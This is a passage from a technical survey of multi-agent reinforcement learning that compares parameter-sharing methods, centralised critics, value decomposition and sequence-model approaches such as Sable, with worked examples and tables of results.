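SePS fixes its groups using data from agents that act at random. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail if agents have similar tasks at first and different ones later. They also describe a harder case, in which agents have identical dynamics and rewards but need different roles. In the XOR game, for example, the two agents must pick different actions, but nothing in their data distinguishes them, so SePS would put them in one group and give them the same policy.

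Christianos and colleagues suggest repeating the grouping with partly trained policies. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an algorithm called HetDPS. It measures a distance between every pair of agents:

$$d_{ij} = \int D\big[F_i(\cdot \mid x),\, F_j(\cdot \mid x)\big]\; p(x)\, dx$$

In the version used for grouping, *x* is an agent's own state and action, and Fᵢ gives the probabilities of agent *i*'s next state, next observation and reward. D measures how much two distributions differ, and p(x) gives more weight to situations that come up often in training. Fᵢ is unknown, so the program trains an encoder on recent games and compares the encoder's outputs for the two agents instead.

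A clustering method then sorts the agents into groups, without the number of groups being set in advance. The program matches the new groups to the old ones so that most agents keep their network. If a group splits, each new group starts with a copy of the old network. If groups merge, the program combines their networks, for instance by averaging the weights.

HetDPS did as well as or better than the other sharing methods in every task that Hu and colleagues tested, including the landmark task and eight StarCraft maps. But it isn't clear that regrouping was the reason. On a landmark task with 30 agents and three colours, the average reward was almost the same with regrouping every 20 updates (−300.6) as with regrouping every 2,000 (−300.1). The agents' colours never change in this task, so one good grouping may be enough.

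HetDPS also trained slowly, at 71% of the speed of full sharing, compared with 95% for separate policies. The number of pairwise distances between agents grows quadratically, from 435 for 30 agents to 19,900 for 200. The argument for using HetDPS is therefore that it makes better use of data.

### A different part of the network for each agent

With grouping, two agents share either all their parameters or none. Masks let agents share only some parameters. A mask is a list of ones and zeros that switches parts of a common network on or off for one agent.

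Kim and Sung's method, SNP-PS, draws a separate random mask for each agent before training, which removes a fixed share of the neurons in each layer. Training then updates each remaining weight with the average gradient of the agents that use it. If each agent loses 10% of a layer, two agents share on average 0.9² = 81% of its neurons, compared with only 1% if each loses 90%.

SNP-PS, which gives each agent a random mask over the shared network, adds no trainable parameters. In a foraging task with six agents, full sharing and SNP-PS both needed 76,000 parameters, full sharing with an agent indicator needed 78,000, and SePS with three groups needed 229,000. SNP-PS also learned faster and reached better results than the other three on the foraging tasks and the StarCraft maps. The gain was especially clear on 5m_vs_6m, where all five units are of the same type. Random masks can give identical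 agents different policies, which SePS has trouble doing.

To check whether pruning alone explained the gain, Kim and Sung gave every agent the same pruned network. This did not beat ordinary full sharing, so the differences between the agents' masks mattered. Removing random weights instead of whole neurons performed worse than full sharing.

However, someone has to choose how much to prune, and the best amount varies between tasks. The StarCraft networks lost at most 10% of each layer. In foraging, where agents earn individual rewards, the critic did best with 90% of its last hidden layer pruned for each agent. This fits Chu and Ye's earlier result that one shared critic struggled to predict different rewards for different walkers.

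Random masks also don't depend on which agents are alike, so a cook may share more of the network with a waiter than with another cook. *Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) combines masks with grouping to avoid this. Its method, AdaPS, finds groups in the same way as SePS, then uses a fixed random network to turn each group's average code into a mask, so all members of a group use the same part of one common network. In the example with 30 agents of three types, AdaPS trains 18,000 parameters, the same number as full sharing. It performed nearly as well as separate policies on the landmark task and best of the tested methods in foraging.

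### Learning the masks

Training can also choose the masks. In Kaleidoscope, which Li, Pan and Zhang (2024), in *Kaleidoscope*, introduced, agent *i* uses weight *k* of the common network only if the weight is large enough:

$$m_i^{(k)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\theta^{(k)}| > \sigma\big(s_i^{(k)}\big) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here θ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the common weight, and σ maps the learned number sᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ to a threshold between 0 and 1. If a weight is 0.4 and the thresholds of agents A and B are 0.3 and 0.5, only A uses the weight. Training adjusts the weights and thresholds together, so the amount of sharing can change as the agents learn.

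The training objective includes a bonus for differences between the agents' masks, because otherwise the masks may become alike. If every mask switches a weight off, the program sometimes resets that weight so that it can become useful again.

Every agent needs a threshold for every weight, so N agents sharing a policy with P parameters need (N + 1)P trained numbers. In the example with 30 agents, that is 558,000, which is more than 30 separate policies need. Sharing still pools experience, since several agents train each common weight, but it saves no memory during training. Afterwards the program can replace each agent's thresholds with a mask of one bit per weight, which takes about 2 kB.

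Li and colleagues report that their method performed better overall than full sharing, separate policies, SePS and SNP-PS across three benchmarks. Performance fell when they removed the diversity bonus or kept the masks fixed. Masking whole neurons also did worse than masking individual weights, whereas Kim and Sung found the opposite for random masks.

In a later comparison, Tessera and colleagues tested Kaleidoscope on four simulated robots whose body parts act as separate agents. On the four-legged Ant, Kaleidoscope averaged a return of 6,161, against 5,270 for separate policies. On the other three robots, the confidence intervals overlapped. Kaleidoscope used five critics in these tests instead of the usual two, so its masks may not explain all of the gain on Ant.

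### A network that produces the agents' weights

Tessera and colleagues propose HyperMARL, in which agents share a hypernetwork instead of sharing policy weights directly. A hypernetwork is a network whose outputs are the weights of another network. Each agent has an embedding, a short list of numbers adjusted during training. The hypernetwork turns this embedding into a full set of weights for the agent's policy, which takes only the agent's observation as input.

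This keeps the agent's identity apart from its observation, whereas an ordinary shared policy with an indicator mixes them in its first layer. The gradient for the hypernetwork's weights ψ has the form

$$\nabla_\psi J = \sum_i \underbrace{\nabla_\psi h_\psi(e_i)}_{\text{identity}}\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[A\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid h_i)\big]}_{\text{experience}}$$

where h_ψ is the hypernetwork, eᵢ is agent *i*'s embedding and θᵢ is the set of weights that it produces. The experience factor is the usual policy gradient for one agent. The identity factor translates it into a change to the hypernetwork, and doesn't depend on which games happen to be in the batch. Noise from an agent's games therefore averages out before its update combines with the others'.

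Tessera and colleagues tested this explanation by also feeding the observation into the hypernetwork. Performance fell both in a task where four agents collect separate pieces of food and in one where 17 agents each control part of a simulated humanoid. In the food task, they also enlarged an ordinary shared policy to match HyperMARL's parameter count, and it still did worse than HyperMARL.

They then repeated the coloured-landmark experiments. The table gives the final returns.

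| Agents and colours | Separate policies | One policy with indicator | SePS | HyperMARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 agents, 3 colours | −217 | −228 | −202 | −191 |
| 30 agents, 3 colours | −415 | −430 | −407 | −398 |
| 30 agents, 5 colours | −403 | −835 | −422 | −418 |
| 30 agents, 5 colours, unequal groups | −411 | −781 | −412 | −390 |

Separate policies, SePS and HyperMARL are statistically indistinguishable in every row. The indicator comes close to them with three colours but falls far behind with five, so avoiding interference is important here, while the choice among the other three methods makes little difference. HyperMARL has the practical advantage that nobody has to find the groups first.

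The drawback is that HyperMARL's hypernetwork is large however few agents there are. If its last hidden layer has 64 units, producing 18,000 weights takes 64 × 18,000 connections plus 18,000 biases, or 1.17 million parameters. That is more than twice the 540,000 parameters in 30 separate policies. Each further agent adds only its embedding, which can be as short as four numbers, so HyperMARL has fewer parameters than separate policies from 66 agents upwards.

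A simpler version has no hidden layer and gives agent *i* the weights wᵢ + b, where wᵢ is specific to that agent and all agents share b. It needs (N + 1)P parameters, the same number as Kaleidoscope. Without b, it is the same as training separate policies.

### Common patterns with individual strengths

Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, reduce the cost of masks by applying them to far fewer numbers. They write each weight matrix W of the common network as

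$$W = U\, \mathrm{diag}(s)\, V^{\top}$$

This is a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each defined by the columns of U and V and multiplied by a strength from the list *s*. All agents share the patterns and some of the strengths, and each agent has its own learned mask for the remaining strengths.

Prism's masks can weaken a pattern as well as remove it. To calculate the mask values, the program divides each maskable pattern's strength by the largest such strength, subtracts the agent's threshold, and replaces any negative result with 0. A relative strength of 0.8 with a threshold of 0.3 gives a mask value of 0.5, so the agent uses the pattern at half strength. With a threshold of 0.9, the mask value is 0 and the agent doesn't use the pattern.

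A layer that connects 128 units to 128 others has 16,384 weights. Kaleidoscope needs 16,384 thresholds per agent for this layer, while Prism needs at most 128 per agent. For 30 agents, the layer takes 507,904 trained numbers with Kaleidoscope and 36,736 with Prism. Most of Prism's total comes from U and V, which together have twice as many entries as W.

Prism saves parameters by limiting how agents can differ. Each agent can change only how strongly it uses the common patterns, so Prism can't represent every possible set of 30 policies. Kim and colleagues still found it competitive with or better than the other methods on foraging, StarCraft and simulated robots, including when every method was limited to half as many parameters as separate policies would use. They tested it only with algorithms that reuse old experience, so its performance with PPO is unknown.

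The next table compares how the number of parameters grows in each design. P is the number of parameters in one policy, N the number of agents and K the number of groups. The example again has 30 agents of three types and 18,000 parameters per policy. It excludes critics and the small networks used to find the groups.

| Method | Trained numbers | In the example | What someone must choose or know |
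|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | N × P | 540,000 | Nothing about the agents |
| SePS | K × P | 54,000 | Number of groups, or an index to pick it |
| HetDPS | K × P, where K can change | 54,000 if it finds the types | How often to regroup |
| AdaPS | P | 18,000 | Number of groups and a masking threshold |
| SNP-PS | P | 18,000 | Share of neurons to remove per layer |
| Kaleidoscope | (N + 1) × P | 558,000 | Strength of the diversity bonus, reset schedule |
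| HyperMARL | About 65P, plus a few per agent | 1,170,000 | Size of embedding and hypernetwork |
| Prism | About 2P, plus one per maskable strength per agent | About 39,000 | Share of common strengths, size of two penalties or bonuses |

These differences hardly matter for small policies, since even HyperMARL's 1.17 million parameters need only 19 MB of memory to train. They would be decisive with billions of parameters per policy, which is one reason teams of language models use small add-ons called adapters instead.

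### Does a more diverse team do better?

Kaleidoscope and Prism both reward differences between masks, on the premise that agents with common weights behave too much alike. Whether more difference helps the team depends on the task. Tessera and colleagues designed two games in which N agents each choose from N actions. In the game of identical actions, separate policies fell far behind a shared one as the team grew. In the game of distinct actions, an agent earns 1 if nobody else picks its action and 1/k if *k* agents, including itself, pick it.

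With 16 agents, separate policies received a reward of 0.64 in the game of distinct actions, while a shared policy received 0.06 without an indicator and 0.13 with one. In the game of identical actions, adding the indicator cut the shared policy's reward from 1.00 to 0.55.

Separate policies look like good specialists in the game of distinct actions, but a comparison with chance suggests otherwise. If N agents each pick an action at random, their average reward is

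$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{N}$$

which is also 0.64 for 16 agents. In the game of identical actions, random choices earn about 0.07, again the same as separate policies. The 16 separate agents had apparently learned almost nothing in either game. They were diverse because nothing had brought them together, which happened to suit one game and not the other. With two agents, separate policies earned 0.88 for distinct actions, against 0.75 for random play, so there they did learn to specialise.

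Results on larger tasks are also mixed. In Kim and colleagues' simulated robots, every agent receives the same observation of the whole body. A shared policy without an indicator would give all the legs the same instructions, so the agents must differ in some way. On Ant, removing Prism's diversity bonus made performance much worse, and doubling it improved performance. In a StarCraft battle where units do well by attacking the same enemy, the size of the bonus mattered less, and the team learned faster when its agents had more of the strengths in common.

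A diversity bonus can make the team worse at its real task. Suppose two agents earn a task reward of 1 for picking the same action and a bonus β for picking different ones. If β is greater than 1, training teaches them to pick different actions and so fail the task. The bonuses in Kaleidoscope and Prism act on masks rather than actions, so their effect is less direct, and a large difference between masks doesn't guarantee different behaviour.

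HyperMARL has no such bonus, and its agents can become similar when that helps. In a navigation task with four agents, the agents' embeddings started at right angles, a distance of 1. The average distance fell to 0.88 when all agents had the same goal and was 1.01 when each had its own. In StarCraft-like battles, where a shared policy already works well, HyperMARL did about as well.

Hu and colleagues found that the useful amount of diversity can differ even between teams with the same members. The StarCraft maps MMM and MMM2 give the player the same ten units of three types. On MMM, the easier map, the agents' policies became more similar. On MMM2, the measured distances between the agents' policies closely matched the unit types.

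They also report that units of a single type developed different roles in some battles. If so, regrouping could find roles that SePS misses. However, their encoder can assign different codes to identical agents, which weakens this evidence. Small distances between such agents may be measurement error.

DiCo, an earlier method, requires the user to specify in advance how different the agents' policies should be, and the right amount is hard to choose. In navigation tasks, Tessera and colleagues could use a published value for two agents with different goals, but struggled to find good values for teams of four and eight. HyperMARL matched or beat DiCo in these tasks, and its advantage increased with team size.

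## What does a centralised critic do, and what does it cost as agents are added?

Grouping, masks and hypernetworks change the policies. The choice of critic is separate and less constrained, because the agents don't need the critic after training.

In the card game Hanabi, for example, each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Yu and colleagues add a player's own cards to the critic's input but not to the policy's. In their football scenarios, every player already observes the full state, so a centralised critic adds no information, and MAPPO and IPPO are the same algorithm.

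This approach doesn't carry over directly to Q-learning, where agents choose actions by comparing learned action values. Lowe and colleagues point out that after training, agents still use the network that estimates those values, so it generally can't rely on inputs available only during training.

### Fixing the actions fixes the environment

A local critic receives only its own agent's action, so it has to average over what the teammates might do, and that average shifts as they learn. Lowe and colleagues avoid the averaging by giving the critic everyone's actions. Let π₁, …, π_N be the agents' policies early in training and π′₁, …, π′_N their policies later. Then

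$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_N, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_N, \pi'_1, \ldots, \pi'_N)$$

Policies influence the next state only through the actions they produce. Once we fix the actions, it makes no difference which policies chose them.

The two pursuers can trap an evader in a corner if both step in. A local critic's value for pursuer A stepping in rose from 1 early in training to 4.5 later, because B had become more reliable. A critic that receives both actions can learn that A earns 5 if both step in and nothing if B stays put. These rewards stay the same throughout training, so a replay buffer can mix old and new attempts without harm.

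However, this argument covers only the next state and the immediate reward. A critic estimates the whole return, which also depends on what all the agents do next. Gronauer and Diepold make this explicit by defining an agent's value function in terms of all agents' policies. Suppose A is two steps from its side of the corner and B is waiting one step from the other side. For the same current state and actions, A's first move is worth 0.99 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.99 if B will step in 20% of the time on the next turn, and 4.46 if B will do so 90% of the time.

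The critic in MADDPG therefore still has a moving target. For a stored transition, the target is

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(\mathbf{x}', a_1', \ldots, a_N'), \qquad a_j' = \mu_j'(o_j')$$

where **x**′ is the information about the next state, and μ′ⱼ and Q′ᵢ are slowly updated copies of the policies and the critic. The program can recompute this target from an old transition using recent policies. With a local critic it can't, because the teammates' old actions have already shaped the stored reward and next observation.

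The argument also requires **x** to contain the full state. In the simplest version of MADDPG, **x** is the list of all agents' observations. If an evader is outside every pursuer's window, its likely position can depend on how the pursuers have been moving, so their policies can again affect the prediction.

### MADDPG trains a critic for every agent

MADDPG uses deterministic policies. Agent *i*'s policy μᵢ outputs one action, such as a force to apply, rather than a set of probabilities. Its gradient is

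$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\, \mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \ldots, a_N)\Big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\right]$$

The second factor is the slope of the critic with respect to the agent's own action. If the agent applies a force of 0.3 and the slope there is positive, a slightly larger force should raise the return. The first factor converts that increase in force into a change in the policy's weights.

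Each critic learns from its own agent's reward, so agents with different or even opposite goals, such as a pursuer and an evader, can train together.

Computing the next actions in the target requires every agent's policy. If those policies aren't available, each agent can learn an approximation of every other agent's policy from its observed actions. For N agents, that takes N(N − 1) extra networks, or 90 for ten agents and 9,900 for 100. Lowe and colleagues also suggest giving each agent several policies and picking one at random for each game, so that opponents don't adapt too closely to a single style.

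One weakness of MADDPG is that it updates each agent's policy using the other agents' actions from the replay buffer, so agent *i* may learn to coordinate with what its teammates used to do. Iqbal and Sha (2018), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sample all the actions from the current policies instead.

### COMA and the problem of credit

When a team receives one common reward, it is hard to tell which agents earned it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. An older remedy, the difference reward, compares the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken some default action. Calculating it usually requires rerunning the simulator for each agent, and someone has to choose the default action.

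Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, use a centralised critic to make the comparison. Their algorithm, COMA, trains one critic Q(s, **a**) for the whole team and gives agent *i* the advantage

$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\; Q\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')\big)$$

The sum is the counterfactual baseline, which is the return the team could expect if agent *i* picked its action again from its policy and the other agents kept theirs the same.

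In the earlier example, pursuers A and B earn their team 10 only if both step in. Each does so half the time, so the state's value, V, is 2.5. A third pursuer, C, is at the far end of the grid and can't affect the result. The table compares the ordinary advantage, Q − V, with COMA's.

| What happened | Q | Ordinary advantage, same for all | COMA: A | COMA: B | COMA: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both step in | 10 | +7.5 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
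| A steps in, B stays | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

In the second row, the ordinary advantage discourages A from stepping in, although B was the one who stayed. COMA's baseline for B is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so B's advantage is −5. A's advantage is 0, because no action by A would have produced a catch while B stayed.

The ordinary advantage pushes C's policy after every round, even though C's action never matters. These pushes average out to zero, because the advantage is +7.5 a quarter of the time and −2.5 the rest, but they make C's gradient noisy. COMA removes them. The two advantages in the first row add up to 10 instead of the team's 7.5 because COMA changes one agent's action at a time rather than dividing a total among the agents.

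Like V, this baseline doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so, as Amato notes, it doesn't bias the gradient. If *b* is such a baseline, its average contribution is

$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\; b = b\, \nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

A critic with one output per joint action would need 390,625 outputs for eight pursuers. COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and has one output for each of agent *i*'s own actions, so it needs only five. One forward pass then gives every value in the sum.

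In 2017, Foerster and colleagues compared COMA with two other centralised critics on small StarCraft battles. One learned only V and used r + γV(s′) − V(s) as the advantage. The other learned both Q and V and used Q − V. The table shows the average percentage of battles won.

| Battle | Agents | V only | Q − V | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 3 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 5 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
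| 5 wraiths | 5 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 5 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

COMA was ahead in all four battles, although its 95% confidence interval overlapped the Q − V method's in all but the wraith battle. The actors were the same in every column, so the gain over Q − V comes from the baseline.

COMA later lost its lead to MADDPG and QMIX, which beat it by a clear margin in a benchmark cited by Yu and colleagues. One possible reason is that COMA's credit assignment depends on the accuracy of its critic. In the example, C's advantage is zero because the critic gives the same value to all of C's moves. A half-trained critic would give them different values, so C's advantage would not be zero.

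### MAPPO and what to feed the critic

MAPPO's simpler critic estimates V from the state and receives no actions, so Lowe and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to it. Like other PPO methods, MAPPO relies on fresh data to keep up with changing teammates. It also has no counterfactual baseline, so C's updates would again vary with other pursuers' luck.

What goes into the value network turned out to matter a good deal. Yu and colleagues compared four kinds of input in StarCraft.

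| Input | Contents | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenated observations | Every agent's local observation, joined together | Lengthens with each agent and omits whatever no agent can see |
| Environment's global state | Position, health and so on for every unit | Omits the agent's identity, its available actions and its distances to other units |
| Agent-specific state | The global state plus the agent's own observation | Contains some facts twice |
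| Pruned agent-specific state | The same without the duplicates | Someone has to find the duplicates |

Concatenated observations worked badly, especially on maps with many agents. The environment's global state did better but fell short on the harder maps. Both agent-specific inputs did well. Pruning made little difference on most maps, but on 27m_vs_30m, which has 27 agents, it raised the median win rate from 85.9% to 93.8%.

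Yu and colleagues also found that MAPPO did worse when it reused each batch too often. For hard tasks, they recommend at most ten passes over each batch, and they recommend PPO clipping that keeps each policy change small. They suspect that smaller changes make the environment less non-stationary for the other agents. They also rescale the critic's targets because returns can vary widely during training, from below −200 to 0 in one navigation task.

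### Critics that grow with the square of the team

Suppose each agent contributes 23 numbers to a critic's input, 18 for its observation and five for its move. With 64 units in the first layer, a critic for N agents has 23N × 64 = 1,472N weights in that layer. If every agent has its own critic, as in MADDPG, the total is

$$N \times 1{,}472N = 1{,}472N^2$$

The table shows what this means for first-layer weights, leaving out biases.

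| Agents | One centralised critic per agent | One centralised critic for the team | One shared local critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13,248 | 4,416 | 1,472 |
| 10 | 147,200 | 14,720 | 1,472 |
| 100 | 14,720,000 | 147,200 | 1,472 |
| 1,000 | 1,472,000,000 | 1,472,000 | 1,472 |

At 16 bytes per weight, this layer takes 236 MB across the critics for 100 agents, which is manageable, but 23.6 GB for 1,000 agents. Memory use can grow even faster in several standard environments, where each agent's observation also gets longer as agents are added. If every observation lists all the other agents, the input to one critic grows with N², and the total number of weights across N critics grows with N³.

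At 100 agents, each critic would have 2,300 inputs, and learning which few of them matter is probably a bigger difficulty than memory. According to *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the number of features such a critic needs grows linearly in the best case and exponentially in the worst as agents are added. The extra inputs can also make the policy gradient noisier.

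A fixed list of inputs also causes trouble when the number of agents changes. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, left MADDPG out of a battle experiment because agents died during the game and MADDPG's critic couldn't handle the changing number.

In small teams, exploration may limit learning more than the critic does. Foerster and colleagues, who trained at most five agents, tried critics with a more efficient structure and concluded that exploration was the bottleneck.

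### Fewer critics or fewer neighbours

The easiest way to reduce the total is to train one critic for the whole team, as COMA and MAPPO do. The total then grows linearly with the number of agents. A single critic suits teams with a common reward, but it has to serve every agent. Iqbal and Sha found that COMA did poorly in two tasks where the agents had different roles.

Another option is to restrict each critic's input to the K nearest agents, as *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) does. With K = 5, a critic in the example has 6 × 23 = 138 inputs however large the team is, and 100 critics need 883,200 first-layer weights instead of 14.7 million. This assumes that distant agents don't matter much. If they do, their changing behaviour is again an unexplained part of the environment.

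### Letting the critic choose whom to attend to

Distance is a poor guide when an agent depends on one particular partner far away. Iqbal and Sha's algorithm, multi-actor-attention-critic (MAAC), learns which agents matter. Agent *i*'s critic is

$$Q_i = f_i\big(g_i(o_i, a_i),\, x_i\big), \qquad x_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \alpha_j v_j$$

Here gᵢ turns the agent's own observation and action into a list of numbers called an embedding, and vⱼ is a similar summary of agent *j*. The weights αⱼ add up to 1. They come from comparing agent *i*'s embedding with each of the others, so they can change from step to step. The length of xᵢ stays the same however many agents there are.

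Each agent has its own f and g, but all agents share the matrices that compute attention, so the number of parameters grows linearly with the number of agents. The number of comparisons still grows quadratically, from 132 for 12 agents to 999,000 for 1,000.

Iqbal and Sha compared MAAC with a version of MADDPG that used the same underlying learning algorithm and about the same number of parameters. The agents had to collect treasure and deliver it to the right bank. MAAC's rewards were 17% higher with four agents, 98% higher with eight and 208% higher with 12.

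MADDPG may have done worse because of its long input, rather than because attention found something useful. In the eight-agent version, giving every agent equal weight worked about as well as attention, and independent learners also did surprisingly well.

A second task gives better evidence for attention itself. Four rovers can't see where they are going, and each depends on messages from one of four towers, with new pairs in every game. Equal attention weights did badly. With learned weights, a rover's critic learned to concentrate on the right tower without any signal identifying it. MAAC also maintained its performance as more pairs were added, while MADDPG did not.

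### Replacing the crowd with its average

Yang and colleagues go further and replace the other agents with their average action. They assume first that agent *i*'s value is an average of pairwise effects, one for each neighbour *k*, and then put the neighbours' mean action āᵢ in place of the separate actions:

$$Q_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{k} Q_i(s, a_i, a_k) \approx Q_i(s, a_i, \bar a_i)$$

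The second step can be justified by writing each neighbour's action as the mean plus a deviation. The deviations sum to zero, so their first-order effects cancel. The remaining terms are bounded if Q is smooth, and they tend to cancel when the agents are alike.

With a small set of possible moves, āᵢ is the share of neighbours making each move. If a neighbour that moves up adds 2 and one that moves left adds 0, and 60% move up while the rest move left, the average contribution is 1.2 regardless of which neighbours make which move. In pursuit with 200 agents, the critic takes five numbers for the teammates' moves instead of 995.

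Averaging the agents' actions discards which agent took which action. In the game where the first half of the team must pick 0 and the second half must pick 1, the winning combination has the same mean as many losing ones, so the mean can't distinguish them. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the mean covers only actions, not how the agents' states are distributed.

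Each agent's action depends on the mean action, which in turn depends on every agent's action. The Q-learning version avoids this circularity by using the mean from the previous step, which can delay agents' reactions to one another, according to *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025).

In Yang and colleagues' largest test, each of N agents picks a number from 0 to 9, and the team's reward depends on the total *x*:

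$$G(x) = x\, e^{-(x-400)^2 / 200^2}$$

With 100 agents, every method did well. With 500 and 1,000 agents, the mean-field methods found a good allocation, but all four alternatives, including a variant of MADDPG, failed to learn.

This comparison is less informative than it looks. The reward is highest when the actions sum to about 445, and 100 agents choosing at random reach 450 on average, which already earns about 98% of the maximum. With 500 agents, random choices sum to about 2,250 and earn almost no reward, so the larger tests also test exploration. The task also suits averaging perfectly, because only the sum of the actions matters.

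The battle game is a harder test, with 64 agents on each side. Mean-field Q-learning beat independent Q-learning there, and the ranking was the same with armies of 8 to 256 agents. But independent Q-learning did far better than the mean-field actor-critic method, so a better critic input didn't make up for a less suitable algorithm.

### Splitting the team's value into parts

Value decomposition gets around the problem with Q-learning by assuming that the team's value has a particular structure. Each agent learns a local value Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), and training combines these into a team value. Value-decomposition networks (VDN), from 2017, simply add them up:

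$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

QMIX, from 2018, combines them with a mixing network that also receives the global state. The only restriction is that raising one agent's value must never lower the team's:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

In both cases, if every agent picks its own best action, the team gets the joint action with the highest Q_tot. Eight pursuers with five actions each therefore compare 8 × 5 = 40 values instead of 5^8 = 390,625. After training, the mixing network is no longer needed, and each agent keeps its local values.

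VDN treats the team's value as the sum of the agents' contributions. In the example with pursuers A and B, its closest fit is 7.5 when both step in, 2.5 when one does and −2.5 when neither does. VDN still identifies the best joint action, but the values are wrong. QMIX can represent this game exactly, because stepping in never makes the outcome worse.

QMIX fails when an agent's better action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. In the XOR game, agent 1 should pick 0 if agent 2 picks 1, and 1 if agent 2 picks 0. QMIX has to rank agent 1's two actions the same way in both cases, so it can't give all four pairs of actions their correct values, though the team may still settle on a winning pair. Both methods also need a common reward and, in their usual form, a limited set of actions to compare.

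QMIX's results depend heavily on the task. In Yu and colleagues' StarCraft tests, it roughly matched MAPPO on most maps but did far worse on two. It won 39% of battles on 27m_vs_30m, where MAPPO won 94%, and 9% on 6h_vs_8z, where MAPPO won 88%. Team size can't fully explain these gaps, because 6h_vs_8z has only six agents. In a more recent comparison on SMAX, a faster StarCraft-like benchmark, QMIX and MAPPO had the same overall score.

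### A thousand agents in one sequence

That comparison comes from *Sable* (Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024), which takes a different approach to large teams. It treats the agents as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. An encoder reads all the observations and estimates a value for each. A decoder then picks the agents' actions one at a time, and each choice becomes an input to the next. PPO trains the whole network.

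An earlier model of this kind, the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), uses attention, which compares every pair of agents. For 1,024 agents that is more than a million comparisons per step. Sable replaces attention with a mechanism called retention. In the decoder, agent *m* updates a running summary *h* and then reads from it:

$$h_m = h_{m-1} + k_m^{\top} v_m, \qquad \text{output}_m = q_m h_m$$

where *k*, *v* and *q* are lists of numbers computed from the agent's input. The summary stays the same size throughout, so 1,024 agents need 1,024 updates. Sable carries the summary over to the next time step, with older information fading, which also gives the team a memory.

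Mahjoub and colleagues tested Sable on 45 tasks, mostly with small teams, and it did best on 34. It trailed on one benchmark, a set of simulated robots, where it scored 0.56 and the best method scored 0.82. Without its memory, Sable did about as well as MAT, so the gains on small teams came from remembering earlier steps rather than from retention itself.

The Neom task was built for larger teams. Its agents have to arrange themselves in a repeating pattern, and all receive the same reward. With 1,024 agents, MAT needed more than the 80 GB available on the graphics card. Independent PPO used little memory, but its performance rose early and then declined. Sable's performance stayed stable, and 40 to 50% of the agents reached the right position. To save memory, Sable processed the agents in groups of 32, so its encoder could no longer exchange information freely across the whole team.

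Sable needs every agent's observation at every step, even after training, so it is a joint controller rather than a centralised critic with local actors. It does, however, avoid the exponential number of outputs. The Neom experiments didn't include MAPPO or MADDPG, so they don't show how an ordinary centralised critic would perform with 1,024 agents.

The computation in related designs also grows linearly with the number of agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) replaces MAT's attention with Mamba, another mechanism that carries a running summary, and matches MAT's performance on standard benchmarks. *Oryx* (2025) adapts Sable to learn from recorded games instead of live play, and its developer, InstaDeep, reports stable performance with 50 agents. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*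 (September 2026) still described Sable as state of the art and built all three of its algorithms on Sable's network.

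## Does a centralised critic give the policies a better learning signal?

Researchers long assumed that a centralised critic gives the policies a better learning signal. Lowe and colleagues suggested that the critic's extra information makes learning easier and helps agents coordinate. Later work credited centralised critics with faster training, lower variance and greater stability. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lyu, Xiao and colleagues objected that nobody had proved or properly tested these claims. Their analysis challenges the claims about coordination and stability.

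### The same gradient on average

Take a team with a common reward in which every agent has its own policy. Agent *i*'s local critic learns Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), the team's expected return given that agent's own history and action. A centralised critic learns Q(**h**, **a**), the expected return given everybody's histories and actions. If both critics have converged to the correct values for the current policies, then

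$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\,\big]$$

The local value is the average of the centralised values over everything the teammates may have seen and may do. In the example with the cornered evader, pursuer A's local value is 1 because the centralised value is 5 when B steps in, which happens 20% of the time, and 0 otherwise.

The policy gradient multiplies the critic's value by ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which depends only on agent *i*'s own history and action. It therefore makes no difference whether the averaging happens before or after the multiplication:

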